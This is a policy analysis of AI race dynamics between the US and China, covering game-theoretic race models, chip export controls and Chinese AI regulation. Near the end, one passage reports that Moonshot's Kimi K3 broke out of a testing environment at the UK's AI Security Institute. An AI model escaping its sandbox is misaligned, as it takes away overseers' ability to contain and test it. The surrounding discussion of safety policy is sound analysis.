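| 25% of compute for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 16% | 99% |
| Only older models may help with AI research | 87% | 36% | 97% |
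| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 47% | 99% |

The last two rules make the leader's own AI safer, and without a rival they would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 68 and 65 per cent. With a rival, they raise the overall risk because they slow the leader down mostly near the end. A risk ceiling has little effect while models are fairly weak and becomes strict when they are most dangerous. The follower then has time to draw almost level, so the world has two extremely capable AI systems instead of one, and the follower's is much less safe. Fixed shares of compute instead spread the delay over the whole period.

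The AI Futures Project had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It thinks a risk ceiling is probably the ideal rule because a ceiling slows development late, when extra time is most valuable and better AI can help with safety research. It prefers a ceiling to fixed shares of compute, which gain most of their time at lower levels of capability. But the group also says that slowing down early might be better if rivals can easily steal or distil models, which is close to the situation Gan considers. It would also let the regulator relax the ceiling if China sped up, whereas Gan keeps his fixed.

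Gan's result also depends on the assumption that the danger ends with the first arrival. In the last column, the risk ceiling is no worse than a race, and the restriction to older models is slightly better. The pause, which looked very good before, lowers the risk by only five percentage points. These rankings are a poor basis for choosing a policy, because any of them could change with assumptions that nobody can yet check. But the model does show that a rule can make one country's AI safer and still increase the total danger.

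The rule that takes compute from customers is an exception to the idea that safety must use up some of the lead. It leaves capability research alone, so the leader advances as fast as before while its customers get less compute. Gan's model leaves out the effect of their lost business on later research.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline set by a rival

A government might promise its citizens both that AI will stay below some level of risk and that the country will not fall behind. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when it can keep both promises. He requires each level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, using the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up. The leader therefore has at most 30 months to finish.

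In Gan's scenario, the ceiling on risk is about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous to meet it, so researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. If all of the country's AI compute went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months.

That fits within 30 months only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 divided by 30). Below that level, no policy can satisfy both promises. The real threshold would be higher, because this calculation leaves no compute for building the model.

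Gan then describes a policy that would work if safety research were at least 69 per cent as productive as he assumes. The leader puts all its compute into safety research for a year. By the end of that year, it has four times as many chips, so it can follow its original development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. At that level of productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent. But customers would get no AI services from the leader's chips for 30 months, which would be very hard for any company or politician to defend.

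A stronger rival makes the two promises harder to keep. If it could catch up in 4.4 months, the leader would have only 22.4 months to finish, and safety research would have to be at least 77 per cent as productive as Gan assumes to meet the same ceiling. The government would have to accept more danger or a greater chance of falling behind, or slow the rival down.

Nobody knows how productive safety research is. Gan chose his figure for it so that a 12-month pause would reduce risk from 75 to 40 per cent, matching numbers that the AI Futures Project had offered only as an example. A regulator that announced a strict ceiling and a firm deadline today would have no way of knowing whether it could meet both.

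### The comparison with chip exports

Alexander thinks people who worry about losing to China should care much more about chip exports than about safety laws. He relies on the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which projected how much new AI compute each country would acquire in 2026. At the time, Nvidia wanted to sell China the B30A, which had half the performance of Nvidia's best chip at about half the price. Buyers can link many chips, so Chinese developers could have matched American computing power for only about 20 per cent more.

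| Policy | New American compute, relative to China's |
|---|---|
| Exports banned, no smuggling | 31 times |
| Exports banned, smuggling continues | 11.2 to 11.7 times |
| B30A exports allowed, moderate Chinese purchases | 3.3 to 4.0 times |
| B30A exports allowed, heavy Chinese purchases | 1.7 to 2.4 times |

Alexander rounds the second figure to ten and the last to about two. The lower number in each range applies if manufacturers can't expand production, so that every chip sold to China means one fewer for America or its allies. In the most extreme scenario, where other American companies also sold their chips, China would have acquired slightly more compute than the United States.

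The formula used for safety costs allows a rough comparison with chip exports. If compute grows fivefold a year, exports that reduce the lead from about 11 times China's compute to about twice as much are equivalent to losing 12 to 14 months of growth, while a 2 per cent safety cost loses 4.5 days. This exaggerates the immediate effect of exports, because the ratios describe one year's new chips and both countries also have older ones. But even if the true figure were a tenth as large, exports would still matter far more than the safety cost.

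Some opponents of safety laws, including David Sacks by Alexander's account, support selling chips to China. Supporters of exports argue that Chinese companies with access to American chips will buy fewer from Huawei, which will slow the growth of China's own chip industry. The Institute for Progress replies that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand anyway, and that Beijing will guarantee it customers whatever the United States sells. If supporters of exports are right about Huawei, opposing safety laws and supporting chip sales are consistent positions over the long run, but people who hold both are accepting a much larger short-run loss of lead than the one they object to in a safety law.

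The United States has since relaxed its export policy, though not as far as the Institute for Progress feared. The government decided in November 2025 not to sell the B30A, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). In December, President Trump agreed to sales of the H200, an older and less powerful chip. A rule published in January 2026 required officials to judge each application separately and limited exports to China to half the number of chips shipped to American customers, according to the Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that a million H200s would increase the AI compute installed in China that year by 250 per cent.

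In July, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more Chinese companies had become eligible to buy H200s but that deliveries were negligible. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the three months to 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why or saying whether it would resume.

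By then the main obstacle had become the Chinese government, which had restricted imports because it wants its companies to depend less on American technology. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters, reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. At the Council on Foreign Relations' rate, those chips alone would have increased the compute China installed that year by about 150 per cent. Because Beijing kept them out, the United States retained much of the advantage that Washington had been prepared to give up.

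The best case for the United States, a 31-fold advantage with no smuggling, was probably never realistic either. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The estimate has a wide range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

These projections also leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. On 16 November the US government issued a rule to stop them from using advanced American chips remotely through foreign data centres. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. In Gan's main scenario, slowing the follower's own research by 25 per cent gives the leader another month and a half before the follower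 can catch up. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles research speed, so the follower would have to lose about 44 per cent of its compute to slow down that much.

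## Does one country's restraint change how much risk its rival takes?

Gan's calculations assume that the follower never slows down, whatever the leader does. A real government would watch its rival and might respond, either by becoming more careful too or by taking more risks because it saw a chance to win.

### When racing is the best reply

People often describe this choice as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither acted selfishly. Whether AI competition fits that description depends on the payoffs.

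Suppose two equally matched countries each choose between developing powerful AI carefully and racing. If only one races, it wins. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Winning is worth 10 points, and a disaster leaves both countries with nothing. A careful country never causes a disaster, but a winner that raced has a 30 per cent chance of causing one. The table gives one country's average payoff under three sets of assumptions about what happens to the loser.

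| Own choice, rival's choice | Losing is worth 0 | Losing is worth 8 | Losing is worth 8, but a loser that raced can also cause a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, careful | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Race, careful | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Careful, race | 0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Race, race | 3.5 | 6.3 | 4.4 |

If the loser gets nothing, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A country that races earns 7 instead of 5 against a careful rival, and 3.5 instead of 0 against a racing one. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, so one country's restraint doesn't change the other's choice, even though both would prefer earning 5 each by being careful to earning 3.5 each by racing.

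When losing is worth 8, each country does best by copying its rival. Game theorists call this an assurance game. One country's restraint can then make the other careful, provided the other believes the restraint is real. In the last column, each country does better by being careful whatever its rival does, because a second country racing adds a second source of disaster.

A disaster hurts both countries in every column, including the prisoner's dilemma, so shared danger does not by itself remove the reason to race. That reason depends more on how bad it is to lose and whether joining the race makes a disaster more likely.

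Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" describes the first column. China's leaders may see the stakes differently. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng contrasts an American quest for "the singularity", when machines surpass people, with a Chinese preference for specialised systems with practical returns. If he is right, Beijing may mind coming second at the frontier less than Washington assumes. He still wants China to compete hard, using subsidies and diplomatic pressure to persuade other countries to adopt its AI.

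### How careful can a leader afford to be?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models safety as a sliding scale rather than a choice between care and racing. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (no danger). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

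A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the gap between them Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by dropping to just below s − Δ, which is then the follower's chance of success. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking is not worth the risk as long as

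s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is above 1. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, the safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can remove the danger completely.

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a law that binds only the leader, but their payoffs show what its effect would be. This table keeps the gap at 0.3 and enmity at 0.5, and assumes the follower knows about the law.

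| Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (no law) | 0.3 | Leader | 40% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 (legal minimum) | 0.5 | Follower | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 (legal minimum) | 0.7 | Follower | 30% | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The follower becomes more careful as the law gets stricter, because it can beat a slower leader while taking fewer risks. The moderate law still makes a disaster more likely, because the winner is less careful than the leader would have been without the law. The strictest law makes the world safer than no law, but the leader's country is worse off because its rival wins. A law that required 0.6 or less would change nothing.

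In this model, a government has more reason to fear that its restraint will let the rival win than that it will make the rival reckless. The result is less reassuring if the follower doubts that the leader will obey its own law, because the follower would then keep its own safety low.

Reducing enmity would help without using up any of the lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies companies that promise to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. If both teams pledge half of their winnings, and each considers money spent on those causes only 20 per cent as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28 and the leader can choose complete safety.

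If only the leader made the pledge, the same payoffs imply that it could raise its safety to 0.86, because only the follower needs a reason not to overtake. A credible American promise to share the benefits of AI might therefore ease a race with less sacrifice than an American slowdown. But such a promise would be hard to make credible because, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge, the winner might become powerful enough to break it.

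### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that the race in their model is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and each team's capability is random, between 0 and 2. The model's formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chances are 0, 56 and 42 per cent, so the race is most dangerous when each team knows only its own capability.

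In their model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If k is a country's capability minus its safety, country 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive the race is. If country 1 is ahead by 0.3, it wins 57 per cent of the time when m is 1 and 95 per cent of the time when m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises a country's chance of winning by more.

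In this version, both countries' capabilities are public knowledge. Countries that learn they are far apart compete less, while countries that learn they are close cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive. They give the example of Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing to support the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

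American disclosure laws add only a little to what Beijing knows, because anyone can already test public models. The US lead over China is small enough that both effects are plausible. If Washington and Beijing think a few months will decide everything, knowing how close they are could make both less careful.

In *International Races for Risky Technologies*, a 2022 draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, each country can use a technology now or wait to understand it better. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this model, a larger gap between leader and laggard raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. The study's summary, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, adds that a moderately hostile laggard will not use a risky technology until it has caught up. An American slowdown that narrowed the gap could therefore make a moderately hostile rival more willing to take risks and a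 bitter enemy less willing.

### Rules that bind every competitor

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between AI developers to find out when regulation helps. Developers advance in steps, and at each step they either take safety precautions, which require time and money, or skip them and move s times as fast. A developer that always skips them has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. Successful behaviour spreads because developers tend to copy whoever is doing well.

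When the final prize is near and much larger than what developers earn along the way, developers who all skip precautions reach it s times as fast but lose it with probability p. They would do better as a group by being careful if (1 − p)s < 1, or p > 1 − 1/s. In the same conditions, careful behaviour spreads without help only if p > 1 − 1/(3s). This threshold is higher because a developer that skips precautions takes the whole prize from a careful rival instead of sharing it.

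If developers move one and a half times as fast without precautions, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Regulation helps only between the two, in what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone. Below that zone, safety rules do the group more harm than good, and above it, developers are careful anyway. In a very long race, income along the way matters more than the prize. Careful behaviour then spreads more easily, and under some conditions the group would gain from taking more risks.

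In this model, regulation creates a chance of catching any developer that skips precautions. American regulators can't catch a Chinese developer, so in the dilemma zone a less careful Chinese company could still win the prize over regulated American ones. The model therefore supports rules that cover both countries much more strongly than rules that cover only one.

### An experiment on falling behind

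There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people played rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Choosing Unsafe also immediately earned 2.4 units against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

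The player who had gone further won 100 units, and players who tied split them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 90 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 45 per cent chance of losing everything.

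The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, 44 per cent of them South African. The researchers found no difference in how safely people played when the maximum risk was 90 per cent and when it was 60, though they had predicted safer play at 90. People's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices.

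The opponent's last move was a better predictor. In the simpler regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. A player with a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move would have about a 70 per cent chance after an Unsafe one. Some of this gap may reflect differences between pairs of players. For players who had just chosen Safe, the odds ratio is 1.9 in the main regression and 1.3 in a regression in the supplement that accounts for these differences. The lower figure is just short of statistical significance.

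The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 per cent. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first move (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

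The experiment has further limits as evidence about governments, several of which Fernández Domingos and Han list themselves. The races were short and had only two players each. The findings about opponents and race position came from exploratory analysis and don't establish cause. Every pair competed under the same rules, so the study can't show that competition itself makes people less careful. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so nobody had to consider a disaster that would harm both sides. If the results suggest anything about China, they suggest that a rival's last move may matter more than being behind, which is mildly encouraging for a country thinking of showing restraint first.

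### How Beijing read the call to slow down

American restraint could plausibly lead China to take either less risk or more. It might strengthen Chinese officials and scientists who favour caution, because they could answer colleagues who say the United States will race ahead if China slows down. They could also cite official statements. According to CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*, the senior diplomat Ma Zhaoxu told the United Nations Security Council in September 2025 that AI must remain under human control.

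Alternatively, Beijing might see restraint as a weakness to exploit, or as a way to hold China back. The first Chinese responses to Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 mostly fit the second view. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the state-run newspaper Global Times dismissed the essay the next day as a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. The same day, a senior Chinese security official published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. On 14 September, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called on all parties to work together.

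These responses don't settle how Beijing would react to restraint alone. Amodei proposed a slowdown together with continued limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and the criticism KPBS quotes is aimed at the limits. In those quotes, no one mocks the United States as weak or objects to American companies taking more care. The essay was also only a proposal, so Chinese officials were not responding to actual American restraint. Their public statements may differ from what they say in private.

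The reaction does reveal a difficulty with Amodei's plan to widen the lead through chip controls. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the level of safety a leader can maintain equals its lead divided by the follower's enmity. If controls widened the lead by 50% but also raised Beijing's enmity by 50%, the leader could maintain no more safety than before.

### Does deregulation spread?

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the United States and China are caught in a loop in which each gives up safety rules for fear of the other, leaving both more exposed to the same dangers. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country should win first and fix the problems later. If the loop is real, a country that kept its rules would weaken the case for deregulation in the other.

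His evidence of American rhetoric is strong. In 2025 OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could weaken national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. President Trump had already revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety, calling its requirements "onerous".

Abiri's evidence about China comes mainly from its July 2023 rules for generative AI. The final version dropped a general licensing requirement and a demand for accuracy that companies could not realistically meet, but kept security assessments and political controls on content. He also cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that lenient regulation may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. Abiri admits that his evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial, because its internal debates are secret.

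The order of events doesn't fit well with a loop in which each country deregulates in response to the other. China relaxed its draft rules in July 2023, when Washington was not deregulating. The next big American step, President Biden's order on AI safety three months later, was towards more oversight. Trump did not revoke that order until January 2025.

The reasons people gave don't fit well either. American companies and politicians mostly pointed to China's progress and ambitions, seldom to lenient Chinese rules. Reuters, which Abiri cites, attributed the Chinese changes to Beijing's wish to support its own industry. The pressure to deregulate has also been weaker in practice than in speeches. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but didn't enact it, and three states have since passed safety laws for frontier developers.

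A weaker version of Abiri's argument still holds. Fear of a rival's progress makes safety rules harder to defend in both countries, even if neither pays much attention to the other's laws. If so, an American disclosure law that barely slows development would give Beijing little reason to relax or tighten its own rules. A real American slowdown would be more likely to change Chinese policy, because it would affect the progress Beijing worries about. It might ease that worry, but it could also persuade Chinese leaders that they had a chance to take the lead.

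## How strictly does China regulate its own models?

The argument that unilateral regulation helps foreign rivals depends on their developers facing a lighter burden. China's rules are stricter than any American state's in one respect. A Chinese company has to file its model with a government regulator before it can offer a chatbot to the public, which California's SB 53 does not require of the companies it covers. But Chinese regulators concentrate on political content, and few of their binding rules address the catastrophic risks that the American laws are meant to reduce.

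### Filing a model

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, published in July 2023. The lead regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), began by managing online content and later took on cybersecurity, data and algorithms, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank.

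The Cyberspace Administration of China sets out the procedure in a notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The procedure covers services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. A company that offers its own model must file it with the national regulator through a local office. A company whose product calls a model that someone else has already filed only has to register with the local office. Once the product is live, the company must show users the model's name and number prominently or on the product's information page.

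If Moonshot launches a chatbot, it has to file the model. If a travel agency then builds a booking assistant on that model, the agency registers the assistant locally and tells its customers which model it uses.

China's filing requirement works much like a licence in practice, although the final version of the 2023 rules dropped a general licensing requirement. Singer and Sheehan describe the CAC as approving applications, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) lists "a licencing regime" among the industry's existing burdens.

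Singer and Sheehan count 64 filings in 2023 and 238 in 2024. For 2026, the regulator's totals appear in its own notice and two Yicai reports, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Subtraction gives the figure for the period in between.

| Period | New services filed | Average per month | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 238 | 20 | 302 |
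| January 2025 to April 2026 | 566 | 35 | 868 |
| May and June 2026 | 120 | 60 | 988 |
| July and August 2026 | 124 | 62 | 1,112 |
| September and October 2026 | 133 | 67 | 1,245 |

The monthly rate has more than tripled since 2024. Singer and Sheehan interpret the early part of this rise as a sign that the authorities had become more confident of controlling models' output, though more companies may simply have applied. The totals show that companies regularly launch new services under this system, but they are weak evidence about delay because they don't include waiting times or the number of failed applications.

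Most of these services do not involve frontier models. The latest additions include three that run on phones and one that offers human-like interaction, which has had its own rules since July 2026. Another 955 products had registered locally by the end of October, up from 598 at the end of June.

### Political content comes first

The CAC's specialist teams audit models and, according to Singer and Sheehan, focus on how often a model responds acceptably to politically sensitive questions. TC260, a standards committee associated with the CAC, has turned the Interim Measures into detailed technical requirements. Singer and Sheehan consider these requirements highly burdensome but say they made it clearer to developers how to comply.

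The emphasis on politics is older than ChatGPT. In March 2022, rules on recommendation algorithms required platforms to promote "positive energy" and socialist values, because personalised feeds could push officially approved stories off the top of the page. Rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023, requiring labels on synthetic content and real-name registration for deepfake services. Some provisions had practical effects, such as platforms adding a switch that let users turn recommendations off. Others, including the demand for positive energy, were too vague to enforce. Both sets of rules gave officials experience of dealing with AI companies, and the registry they built for algorithms became the basis of the filing system for generative AI.

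Singer and Sheehan also suggest why the CAC might have become a little more relaxed about chatbots. If a chatbot gives a forbidden fact about Taiwan or Tiananmen, one user sees it, whereas a social media post can reach millions.

Other duties mainly protect consumers. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content with both a visible notice and data hidden in the file. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes tougher enforcement this year, driven by the labelling rules and new rules for particular industries. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026), an article on a minor news site, reports that the CAC has punished apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI over labelling.

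Chinese authorities have also started to build a safety benchmark for large models, as Chen reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026). Chen mentions two concerns, data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Both matter to customers, but neither is a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it.

### Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control

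In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* (July 2026), three of the newsletter's staff writers discuss whether Beijing could catch a dangerous model before its release. Aqib Zakaria doesn't think regulators check for cyber or biological capabilities. If he is right, officials would learn that a model was unusually dangerous only if its developer told them and they believed the developer. Irene Zhang agrees that no such test formally exists, but thinks the CAC probably stays in close contact with the laboratories and has a good idea of what their models can do. Lily Ottinger's impression from talking to Chinese researchers is that they make their models exactly as safe as the law requires, because they are short of compute and see safety as an obligation to fulfil.

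These are informed opinions from a podcast, and Zhang's point about private contacts is hard for an outsider to check. But the record of one prominent model supports Zakaria. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, when the filing system was three years old. The model later broke out of a testing environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that it did not go on to attack other companies' websites, but that researchers said the test showed it lacked cybersecurity controls.

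Much of China's work on catastrophic risk is voluntary. In early 2025, sixteen Chinese companies announced safety commitments similar to those that developers from around the world had made at a Seoul summit the year before. The China AI Safety and Development Association launched a few weeks later and presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer and Sheehan find its claim to government support credible. Thomas Mahnken was therefore wrong to suspect, several months later, that China had no parallel discussion of AI's risks, but that discussion had produced few binding requirements.

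China's leaders have been quicker to call for AI safety than to legislate for it. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, but for months afterwards there was no clear sign of a government-connected institution to run it. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said in a speech that China must ensure that "AI always remains under human control".

More concrete plans followed in November, when Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planner, announced safety standards that would cover models from development to operation. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a Vietnamese news report, describes them as among the fullest guidelines yet for preventing a loss of control. Wang said developers must disclose safety risks, incidents and security flaws, which resembles what the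 American state laws require. He also promised transition periods, and sandboxes where companies in each industry could experiment and correct mistakes. These are still plans, and the standards could turn out to be strict or mostly symbolic.

### Loosening and tightening

Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing tightens its rules on AI when it feels technologically strong and loosens them when it feels weak. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

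| Period | How China saw its own AI | Economy | Approach to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | About 6.5% growth a year | Heavy investment, minimal regulation |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Largely level with the US | 8.4% growth in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies; rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | 3.1% growth in 2022 | Softer rules for generative AI |
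| Since early 2025 | Confident again, after DeepSeek's R1 | Weak | Labelling rules; closer control of DeepSeek |

The clearest example of leniency comes from the third period, when regulators softened the 2023 rules. After the CAC published its draft that April, Chinese scholars proposed changes in meetings and articles, and companies lobbied quietly, including Baidu, which had released a limited version of its chatbot a month before the draft. The final version, published three months later, included many of the suggestions.

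The NDRC, whose job is economic growth, signed those rules second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. In the Chinese system, the order of signatures reflects influence. As the NDRC's role grew, officials began assessing how a proposed rule would affect the economy and business confidence before adopting it. China also put off a comprehensive national AI law. Singer and Sheehan quote the title of an article by Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." American opponents of regulation make much the same argument.

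Singer and Sheehan's theory divides nine years into four periods after the fact, so it was bound to fit those years fairly well. When they published it in July 2025, they were unsure what would come next, because confidence and the economy had started to favor opposite policies. Since then, Chinese models have come closer to American ones and Beijing has mostly tightened its rules, with more enforcement, proposed export controls and the planned safety standards. The theory predicts this tightening if confidence matters more than growth.

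Another explanation for the tightening is a series of cyberattacks by AI agents in the same months, which gave Chinese officials reason to worry whether or not they felt confident. Ding and Anderson report that CrowdStrike, an American security company, found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. If Beijing is responding to danger, Chinese developers may face more safety rules as their models improve. That would weaken the assumption that an American rule leaves Chinese developers free to carry on as before.

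### How heavy is the burden?

Delayed launches would be the most direct evidence that China's rules slow its developers, but the recent delays seem to have other causes. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who told Reuters that new American limits on overseas computing power could push Z.ai's GLM-5.5 from November into 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told VOA that those limits would mainly affect the large training runs behind flagship models. He expects American measures against distillation to affect the updates released between flagship models sooner.

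The rules probably do burden developers, who have to prepare an application, test their models on political questions and adjust the answers. Much of that work is the same for small and large companies, so it takes a bigger share of a small company's budget, and Chinese laboratories have far less compute than their American rivals. Ottinger's remark about researchers who do only what the law requires suggests that they notice the burden.

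Chinese companies also face pressure beyond the written AI rules. During the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, the government stopped the payments company Ant Group's stock market listing at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. That is 2,800 times the largest penalty for a single violation of SB 53. The fine was unrelated to AI safety, but an executive who remembers it will probably take an official's informal request seriously.

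DeepSeek has faced this kind of pressure since its success. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that provincial officials screen investors before they can meet its leaders and have told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees have reportedly handed in their passports because they may know state secrets. Such controls might help DeepSeek by keeping its researchers from leaving for a rival, but they also make it harder to raise money and to exchange ideas abroad.

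Investment figures are just as hard to interpret. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the year to the first quarter of 2025, even as DeepSeek was impressing people worldwide. Singer and Sheehan attribute the fall to slow growth, regulatory scrutiny and geopolitical uncertainty, but the figure doesn't show how much each contributed. American rules probably also contributed, since the US Treasury restricts investment in Chinese AI.

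China regulates AI research more lightly than public launches. Its filing system applies to services, and a company that trains a model for its own researchers to use isn't yet offering one, so the company's main formal duties start when it prepares to launch. SB 53 goes further here because it can require an American company to tell the state, in quarterly summaries, about the risks of a model it hasn't released.

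### Limits on exporting the best models

In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had spent a month talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's best models. According to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*, which relays the report, the limits could apply to both closed and open-weight models, including unreleased ones. One source said officials had also suggested treating the theft or leak of proprietary AI as a national security offence.

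This would be surprising, since cheap models that anyone can download have made Chinese AI popular around the world. Kendra Schaefer, who studies technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, said on the Trivium China Podcast that a permanent ban on exporting open models would give up the most momentum China has ever had in the global technology market. But she also saw why officials were worried. A company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. If someone used a Chinese model to attack another country, or China itself, Beijing would share the blame. Scott Singer similarly said in The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* that China would have to accept that "some models will eventually become dangerous".

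Officials also had commercial concerns. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up that developed AI agents in China before moving to Singapore. Beijing had the deal reversed after a security review. Schaefer says the case made regulators realise they needed better tools to stop valuable technology from leaving.

On 16 October 2026 the ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. It would ban exports of six and require licences for the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). One ban would cover AI that writes malicious code capable of evading detection and attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Another would cover models trained on what Chinese law calls core data, according to the American law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten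 Restrictions* (2026). AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would need an export licence if it met certain benchmarks.

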